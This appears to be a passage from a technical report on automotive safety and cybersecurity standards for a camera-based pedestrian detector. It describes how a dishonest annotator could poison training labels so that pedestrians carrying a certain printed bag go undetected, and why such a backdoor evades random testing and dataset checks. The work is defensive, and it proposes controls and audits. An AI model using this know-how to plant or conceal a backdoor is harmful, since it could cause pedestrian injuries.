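- reuse of existing certificates for trusted parts, such as cryptographic libraries, secure boot and secure updates
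- patch-management rules that cover new models, new runtime software and retraining

The missing catalogue matters most for a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) because, without it, two laboratories could test the same detector against different attacks, and a carmaker could not compare their certificates.

Wallace Ruiz also drafts a sample requirement that altered inputs within set limits must not push the prediction error above a set bound. Laboratories would test this with random changes or public tools at level 2 and with the field's best attacks at level 3. Levels 4 and 5 would require formal or semi-formal arguments. A detector with a backdoor could pass, because its trigger, such as a printed bag, may fall outside the limits on altered inputs.

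The proposed evaluation covers the weights, the processing before and after the network, interfaces, runtime software, and the mechanisms for updates and retraining, but does not list training data. A certificate would apply only to the evaluated configuration, and every retraining produces a new detector. Without rules for such changes, a carmaker might have to choose between an old certified detector and a better uncertified one.

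Other parts of the braking system are closer to certification. SESIP already has predefined requirements for code update mechanisms. Its requirements for automotive image sensors were in their second draft in spring 2026, and Forestieri and Wallace expected the final version by early 2027. The example car could therefore have a certified camera sensor and certified update software before anyone can certify its detector.

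## How cybersecurity goals for training data connect to safety goals

A certificate would show how well the detector resists attack, but not how reliably the car has to brake for pedestrians. Safety engineers set that requirement under ISO 26262, usually in a different team from the one that writes the TARA. A poisoned detector concerns both teams because an attacker causes the fault and the result is the kind of injury safety engineers work to prevent.

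### Six steps for two analyses

In April 2026 Svetlana Pavlitska, Christopher Gerking and Marius Zöllner proposed a single workflow for the HARA and the TARA in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*. They apply it to a camera-based perception module in a car that can drive itself at least some of the time. The workflow covers five weaknesses of neural networks: poor performance in unfamiliar scenes, heavy demand for computing power, decisions that people cannot explain, implausible outputs, and sensitivity to altered inputs.

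| Step | In the HARA | In the TARA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Item | The perception module | The same module |
| 2. Functions and assets | Ways each weakness could make the module malfunction | Assets, their security properties and the security goals |
| 3. Sources of harm | Hazards | Threat scenarios |
| 4 and 5. Risk | Severity, exposure and controllability, which give an ASIL | Impact and feasibility, which give a risk level |
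| 6. Response | Safety goals | Treatment decisions |

If a network is sensitive to altered inputs, the hazard is that a crafted input makes it misclassify something and the car crashes. The researchers give this hazard the worst controllability class because, from SAE Level 4 upwards, no driver is ready to take over. The TARA lists three threats under this weakness: an attacker places a crafted object in the scene, uploads manipulated images into the training data, or puts a sticker on a vehicle so that the network classifies the road as empty.

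The five weaknesses have nine rated threats between them. Five carry a high risk, three a medium risk and one a low risk. Poisoning is the only threat with high feasibility, and the stated reason is "easy injection".

The joint layout is most useful where the two analyses differ. If the network reports a pedestrian floating in mid-air, the problem is fairly small in the safety analysis, since the driver may be able to regain control, but larger in the security analysis, because an attacker could produce such outputs on purpose.

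### The "easy injection" rating and the missing asset

The feasibility rating fits only some attackers. The earlier illustrative sums support it for a dishonest annotator (11) and an intruder with easy write access (7), but not for an intruder with difficult access (16) or an outsider who has to invent a roadside method (23). Pavlitska and colleagues don't say who uploads the images or where the dataset is kept, so their rating could refer to any of these attackers.

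A high rating is still a sensible starting point for a carmaker with no evidence about its own controls. The researchers acknowledge that they assigned the levels using their own judgement, without incident data or a panel of experts. An agreed scale may come later. *Application of attack potential to deep learning-based technology* (2025), an entry on the website of Serbia's standards institute (ISS), describes a planned international standard with an attack-potential table for image recognition, including autonomous driving. The standard had only just become a registered project in September 2025.

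The choice of assets is harder to defend, because the threat with the highest feasibility goes through the model update and training pipeline, which Pavlitska and colleagues set aside. They define six assets and set aside three: this pipeline, the runtime environment, and the configuration and calibration data. Their reason is that the five weaknesses do not directly affect these three, which is consistent with the paper's focus on neural networks rather than the servers that train them.

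The analysis links poisoning to the asset "DNN behaviour" and does not list the dataset as an asset, yet the chosen treatment is to monitor the dataset's integrity. It also sets security goals in step 2, before rating any threats, whereas under ISO/SAE 21434 a goal follows from the decision to reduce a risk. A high rating for poisoning therefore cannot produce a goal for the data. The tables omit the threat of someone replacing an approved model in the registry.

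The safety goal for this weakness also has this gap. It requires the network to withstand manipulation of "sensor inputs or the environment", which covers a printed bag held up to the camera but not the deletion of labels, which made the bag dangerous. A carmaker could fix the workflow by restoring the pipeline to the asset list and repeating steps 2 to 6 for it.

### What severity carries from one analysis to the other

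The strongest formal link between ISO/SAE 21434 and ISO 26262 is the injury scale. ISO/SAE 21434 requires analysts to derive safety impact from ISO 26262's severity classes, S0 to S3.

| Safety impact in the TARA | Severity class in the HARA | Injuries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severe | S3 | Life-threatening with survival uncertain, or fatal |
| Major | S2 | Severe, or life-threatening with survival probable |
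| Moderate | S1 | Light or moderate |
| Negligible | S0 | None |

If the safety team has rated a collision with a pedestrian S3, the cybersecurity team can use that rating to classify the safety impact as "severe". If the two teams' ratings disagree, they may be considering different accidents.

ISO/SAE 21434 also requires a company to identify the disciplines that interact with cybersecurity and to maintain channels for exchanging information with them. ISO 26262 has a matching requirement for functional safety. Neither requirement specifies sharing labelling error rates or the names of annotation suppliers, so a company could hold monthly meetings without discussing the dataset.

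### A rare failure that somebody chooses

The calculations differ after the severity rating. ISO/SAE 21434 combines impact with attack feasibility, while an ASIL combines severity with exposure (how often the driving situation occurs, from E1 to E4) and controllability (how well people can avoid the harm, from C1 to C3). Adding the three class numbers reproduces the table in ISO 26262. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management.

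Suppose that engineers rate the missed pedestrian S3. An average driver meets someone crossing the road in this way at least once a month, which is E3. Between 90% and 99% of drivers would brake in time by themselves, which is C2. The sum is 3 + 3 + 2 = 8, so the safety goal gets ASIL B. (The ratings are invented for the example.)

Now suppose the detector fails only for people who carry a bag with a certain print. Most drivers would meet such a person less than once a year, which is E1. The sum falls to 3 + 1 + 2 = 6, and the hazard needs no ASIL. ISO 26262 warns engineers against dividing situations so finely that the ASIL drops, so a careful team would keep the broader situation and ASIL B. Neither analysis accounts for a person who deliberately raises the exposure by buying the bag and carrying it across a busy road every afternoon.

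The TARA rating reflects the possibility that someone causes the failure deliberately, but not the driver's ability to prevent a crash. If an annotator is dishonest, the same failure has high feasibility and a risk value of 5, regardless of how many drivers would have braked in time. The safety and cybersecurity results can therefore lie at opposite ends of their scales even if neither team has made a mistake.

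Random testing has the same blind spot as exposure. If one pedestrian in 100,000 carries the bag, a test set with 50,000 pedestrians has a 61% chance of containing no bag at all:

0.99999^50,000 ≈ 0.61

Even if one bag appears in the test, the detector's failure adds only one miss. The clean detector in the *SecMLOps* case study missed 9.9% of mostly visible pedestrians. At that rate, the test would already have about 4,950 misses, and no one would investigate one more. A low miss rate is good evidence about pedestrians like those in the test, but not about pedestrians an attacker deliberately chooses.

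*The Interaction between "Artificial Intelligence" and "the Safety and Security of Cyber Physical Systems"* (Wooderson, Ward and Nakanishi, 2025) also warns that backdoor patterns can get past normal detection methods, and lists training data poisoning among the possible attacks on object detection in automated cars. All three writers work for the HORIBA group, two of them at its vehicle engineering company, HORIBA MIRA. The delivery-rider experiment showed that real backdoors may be less precise than the invented one, so tests with many similar bags and items of clothing would be more likely to find one than a larger random sample.

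### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks of a dataset

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, was published in December 2024 and deals directly with training data. It extends ISO 26262 to systems that use AI. According to Wooderson and colleagues, it supplements the older standard and does not replace it. Engineers first design the system under ISO 26262 and allocate safety requirements to its parts. They then apply ISO/PAS 8800 to the parts that use AI, such as the pedestrian detector.

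Its clause on data describes a lifecycle in which engineers develop requirements for a dataset, design and build it, verify that it meets the requirements, validate that it suits its purpose, and maintain it. They also carry out a safety analysis of the dataset. Abbaspour and colleagues list nine properties that a dataset should have according to the document: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability.

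Abbaspour and colleagues use "integrity" more narrowly than a goal shared by safety and cybersecurity would require. When they check published datasets for it, they look for controls against corruption or processing errors. A checksum that detects data corrupted by a damaged disk would count. It would also detect a crude attack, but someone who can rewrite the labels can often rewrite the checksum too.

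The scope lists three causes of unsafe behaviour: output insufficiencies (the AI's answers are not good enough), systematic errors and random hardware errors. Poisoning produces an output insufficiency, so a safety engineer who finds the missing boxes has good reason to act. But ISO describes the document's safety analysis as "focused on insufficiencies", so it covers what is wrong with the data rather than who could access the data. The TARA is still needed to assess how many people can edit a label and how much effort an attack takes.

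The document's scope has other limits that affect the pipeline. Hazard analysis stays at vehicle level, under ISO 26262 and related standards. The document excludes the development of AI elements outside the vehicle and gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI. Both exclusions apply to an auto-labelling model on a server, even though it draws many of the boxes the detector learns from. ISO allows companies to use the document as a reference for such outside elements where nothing more specific exists, and a carmaker would benefit from doing so.

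The corresponding security standards are less advanced. In August 2025, Wooderson and colleagues described two AI security standards, a European one and ISO/IEC 27090, as being at an early stage. ISO already plans to revise ISO/PAS 8800, and the revision would be a good opportunity to state where responsibility for dataset integrity passes between the safety and cybersecurity teams.

### Qualcomm's chain from requirement to measurement

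Abbaspour and colleagues' dataset framework, which first appeared in November 2025, makes these properties measurable. A safety requirement on the AI system leads to a dataset requirement, which leads to a measurement with a pass mark and a recorded result. Reviewers check that each dataset requirement traces back to a requirement on the AI system, so that nobody collects data without a reason.

Engineers test the requirements with methods from software engineering. For example, the training and validation data must contain at least 10,000 images, all annotated. A set of 11,000 annotated images passes, but a set of 9,000 fails, as does a set of 11,000 with only 9,500 annotated. Another requirement is that no more than 70% of a pedestrian may be hidden, so a label of 70.0% passes and one of 70.1% fails. They also guess at likely errors from experience, such as a detector mistaking shadows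 for obstacles, and create scenes to test for them.

A poisoned dataset could pass all of these checks. If an attacker deletes the bounding boxes around every person with a certain bag, the number of images stays the same, and so does the degree to which the remaining pedestrians are hidden. An image that keeps any of its boxes would presumably still count as annotated.

The framework's four safety analyses do not fill the gap, at least as Abbaspour and colleagues present them.

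| Method | How it works | Their example | How it could include an attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HAZOP | Apply guidewords such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to the data | No pedestrians at night | Ask who could cause each deviation on purpose |
| Fault tree analysis | Trace an accident back to its causes | Too few pedestrian examples | Add a branch for deleted labels |
| FMEA | List how each part or process can fail | Labelling errors and omitted scenarios | Add deliberate failures chosen to escape review |
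| STPA | Look for unsafe control actions in the whole system | A shift in the data that makes the model fail | Treat an approval given under a stolen account as an unsafe action |

Every example in the third column is an accident. The last column is an extension and not part of the framework. Abbaspour and colleagues leave unauthorised changes, access control and threat modelling to future research, so their analyses do not cover tampering.

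Engineers can often assume that two accidental failures are independent, so both rarely happen at once. An attacker can cause both together, for example by deleting a label and disabling the check on it. Adding attackers to a safety analysis would therefore take more than extra rows. Abbaspour and colleagues note that FMEA may miss interactions between failures, which makes it the weakest of the four methods for analyzing attacks unless engineers combine it with attack trees.

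They also record which of the nine properties published datasets and tools support with explicit evidence. Five of the nine datasets and tools have explicit evidence for integrity, including the KITTI and Waymo driving datasets. For the datasets, this evidence includes calibrated sensors and published evaluation software. A cybersecurity engineer who saw "integrity: explicit" in a safety file could easily mistake it for proof that nobody had tampered with the labels.

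### CAL and targeted attack feasibility

Safety engineers use the ASIL to decide how rigorously to work. The nearest equivalent in cybersecurity is the cybersecurity assurance level (CAL), which first appeared in an annex of ISO/SAE 21434. A joint ISO and SAE group is developing it further in ISO/SAE PAS 8475.

The analyst assigns a CAL to each cybersecurity goal, based on the impact rating and the attack vector. Wooderson (2026) explains in *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives* that requirements inherit the level from their goal, and engineers develop each component to the highest level among its requirements. The draft has three levels: basic, intermediate and advanced. Lightman (2025) adds in *Overview of PAS 8475* that the level should depend on stable factors and not directly on risk, which can change over time. If a public toolbox adds an attack on pedestrian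 detectors, the risk value may rise from 2 to 5, but the CAL stays the same.

The second concept is targeted attack feasibility (TAF), the feasibility rating that an attack path should have once the controls are in place. The TAF sets how strong the result of the engineering work must be, while the CAL sets how thoroughly engineers do that work. *Updates on Activities in PWI 8475 CAL/TAF PAS* (Krzeszewski, 2024) gives three levels, which are TAF 1 (medium feasibility), TAF 2 (low) and TAF 3 (very low).

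A TAF could be useful in a labelling contract. In Lightman's example, a carmaker gives a component supplier a target of TAF 1 for a communication path without showing the supplier the rest of the vehicle's architecture. A carmaker could similarly tell an annotation company how difficult tampering must be without disclosing how the car's braking system works.

The target for the pedestrian detector follows from the risk matrix. With severe impact, the risk value is 4 at TAF 1, 3 at TAF 2 and 2 at TAF 3. A company that reduces every risk of 3 or more therefore needs TAF 3, which requires a sum of at least 25. In the annotation case, random assignment and double labelling together raised the dishonest annotator's sum to 24. An analyst under pressure could raise one of the ratings to gain the missing point, so the carmaker should ask for another control instead. The path through the labelling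 instructions would also have to meet the target, and without controls its sum is 11.

Neither concept has a final text yet. Krzeszewski expected publication in October 2025, and Wooderson's *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (2025) gave early 2026 as the expected date. ISO later listed the document at the approval stage, and *Road vehicles* (2026), an entry from the German standards institute DIN, shows a draft dated July 2026. There is no sign of a published version since. The TAF will probably appear only in an informative annex, which would make its use optional.

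As of December 2024, according to Krzeszewski, the draft did not apply the CAL to Clause 5 of ISO/SAE 21434, which includes the rules on tool management and information security. A carmaker could therefore have a goal at the highest CAL for the detector and still have no guidance on how strictly to control the software that labels its training data.

### Why an ASIL does not convert into a CAL

The two scales look alike, especially in Wooderson's comparison of who should assess the work, although the cybersecurity column in that comparison is a proposal.

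| Assessment | Functional safety | Cybersecurity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not required | ASIL A | CAL 1 |
| Recommended, by a different person | ASIL B | No equivalent |
| Required, by someone outside the team | ASIL C | CAL 2 |
| Required, by someone outside the department | ASIL D | CAL 3 |

ASILs and CALs are determined from different inputs, so the table does not convert one into the other. Exposure and controllability affect only the ASIL, while the attack vector affects only the CAL.

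The pedestrian detector's safety goal has one ASIL, but several cybersecurity goals may support it. One covers a label store that suppliers reach over the internet, and another covers an archive of original recordings kept in a locked room without a network connection. The impact is the same, but the attack vectors differ, so the goals may get different CALs. If they do, a chart that assigned a single CAL to ASIL B would be wrong for one of them. Other cybersecurity goals, such as keeping customers' recordings confidential, have a CAL but no ASIL because a leak would not injure anyone.

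The teams can still share methods. The draft of PAS 8475 lists analysis of requirements, equivalence classes, boundary values and error guessing as ways to derive test cases. Abbaspour and colleagues use the same four to test datasets. The draft also includes mutation testing, in which engineers insert faults into a program to see whether the tests find them. Planting false labels among real ones applies the same idea to data, so one exercise could provide evidence for both teams.

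### A full chain for the pedestrian detector

The chain below connects the safety goal to evidence about labels. The numbers are invented, and a carmaker would have to derive its own.

| Link | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Safety goal (ASIL B) | The car brakes for a pedestrian in its path if the driver does not react in time |
| Requirement on the detector | Within half a second, it reports at least 99% of pedestrians up to 40 m away, in every listed group |
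| Dataset requirement | In every listed group, at most 0.5% of pedestrians lack a correct box |
| Cybersecurity goal | No one person can add, change or remove scenes, labels or labelling instructions unless someone else notices before training |
| Controls | Random assignment, independent double labelling, a signature over each image with its label, and a copy of the instructions that the carmaker keeps |
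| Evidence | The share of planted omissions that reviewers find, signature checks before each training run, and a log of changes to the instructions |

The first three links belong to safety and would exist without an attacker. The dataset requirement is based on the assumption that the cluster trains on the same labels that engineers check, and that nobody has deliberately arranged the labelling errors. The cybersecurity goal protects this assumption. It covers more than the goal suggested at the start of the running example, which protected label files only after they left the annotator and so did not address a dishonest annotator.

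The words "in every listed group" come from the threat analysis. A safety engineer might reasonably set one limit for the whole dataset. With a million labelled pedestrians, a limit of 0.5% allows 5,000 missing boxes, so an attacker who needs to delete 1,000 could do so and the dataset would still meet its specification.

The same limit is much tighter when applied to groups of pedestrians. If 50,000 of the pedestrians carry a bag of any kind, 1,000 deleted boxes amount to 2% of that group, four times the 0.5% limit. Engineers do not have to guess the printed pattern, because the deletions would exceed the limit in any group under 200,000 that contains them all. However, a carmaker would have to label far more carefully than was done for two well-known public datasets, where accidental omissions run at 2.4% and 3.6% even for clearly visible objects.

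Planting errors in the data can give fairly strong evidence about one kind of attack, the deletion of boxes. Suppose that engineers secretly delete 300 boxes and the reviewers find every one. If the reviewers caught only 99% of such deletions, the probability of finding all 300 would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The carmaker can therefore be 95% confident that the reviewers catch at least 99%. This holds only for deletions like the planted ones, and someone has to restore the boxes before training so that the deletions don't poison the data.

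### When security delays a safety fix

A conflict between safety and security tests whether the chain linking their goals helps people decide what to do. Suppose field reports show that the detector misses wheelchair users at dusk. Engineers collect more scenes and retrain it, and the new version fixes the fault. Two days before release, the annotation supplier reports that an employee has been deliberately deleting bounding boxes. The security team stops the release. The safety team objects because each week of delay leaves vehicles on the road with a known fault.

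Engineers should first check whether the cars already run a version trained on that person's labels. If they do, holding back the new version protects far less than it seems to, since any backdoor may already be in the fleet. If they don't, perhaps because the person joined the supplier last month, holding it back could keep a backdoor out of the cars.

Suppose the known fault causes two collisions a month across the fleet and the investigation takes six weeks. Delaying the new version until the investigation ends would then allow three more collisions. If there is a 5% chance that the new version has a working backdoor, waiting is better only if the backdoor would cause more than 3 / 0.05 = 60 collisions before the carmaker could withdraw that version. Safety engineers can use field data to estimate how many collisions the fault causes. The TARA provides neither the probability of a backdoor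 nor the number of collisions it would cause. Its feasibility rating is not a probability and does not account for motive.

The engineers can usually also remove the suspect person's images and retrain the detector. If these images make up 2% of the dataset, the new detector will probably be almost as good. But if the same person labelled most of the wheelchair scenes, removing them would undo the fix, so someone would have to relabel those scenes before retraining. In either case, the engineers have to repeat the evaluation. Abbaspour and colleagues cite the principle "changing anything changes everything", which applies even to a small deletion.

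ISO/PAS 8800 has separate headings for evaluating risk in the field, countermeasures, and retraining and re-approving a model. A carmaker could add its rule for security holds to the procedure that covers these steps. The rule would name the person who can lift a hold, set a deadline for the decision, and state what happens to cars on the road in the meantime, such as a warning to drivers.

Safety and cybersecurity goals also conflict in everyday work. Safety engineers may want a few specialists to label images of wheelchair users, because general annotators mislabel them. Random assignment would give the specialists only a fraction of these images. If they label all of them, the window of opportunity is rated easy again and, without double labelling, the attack potential sum falls from 20 back to 11. Having a second specialist label each image independently would be a reasonable compromise,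 but it raises the sum only to 15, which still leaves a risk value of 4.

### One analysis or two

There are good reasons to keep the HARA and the TARA separate. A HARA changes slowly, while a new attack can require changes to a TARA at any time, and few safety teams would want to review every ASIL after a toolbox update. The two analyses also require different skills, and someone who can judge how drivers react may know nothing about stolen credentials. Finally, TARA results are sensitive, so a combined document would either expose them to too many people or keep the HARA from people who need it.

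Separate safety and cybersecurity analyses can also expose each other's mistakes. In a joint workflow, both start from the same item definition, so a mistake there affects both. Pavlitska and colleagues define their item as the perception module in the car, and neither their safety analysis nor their cybersecurity analysis produces a goal for the training data. A separate cybersecurity team that started with the company's servers might have noticed the omission.

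Safety and cybersecurity teams have reason to work together because some problems may be assigned to neither team. Abbaspour and colleagues trace data to safety requirements but do not consider attackers. Pavlitska and colleagues do, but they exclude the development pipeline. Each approach suits its purpose, but a carmaker that used both in separate departments could still have nobody responsible for deliberate changes to labels.

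BSI's *Connected automotive ecosystems impact of security on safety code of practice* (PAS 11281) is British guidance on how security affects safety. It aims to protect safety by finding cyber problems that could cause real-world harm. A reseller's page, en-standard.eu's *Connected Automotive Ecosystems* (2026), dates the current edition to 7 April 2026. BSI includes manufacturing and the supply chain in the code's scope, so it covers an annotation supplier more naturally than ISO/SAE 21434 does, but carmakers can choose not to follow a code of practice.

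Separate safety and cybersecurity analyses with a fixed exchange of information seem better than one merged document. The safety team would give the cybersecurity team its severity ratings and dataset requirements. The cybersecurity team would return a list of the groups an attacker could target and of any requirement that relies on unaltered data. Both teams would sign off changes to the labelling instructions, because a new rule on which pedestrians need a bounding box can be a safety improvement, an attack, or an honest mistake, and its wording may not show which.
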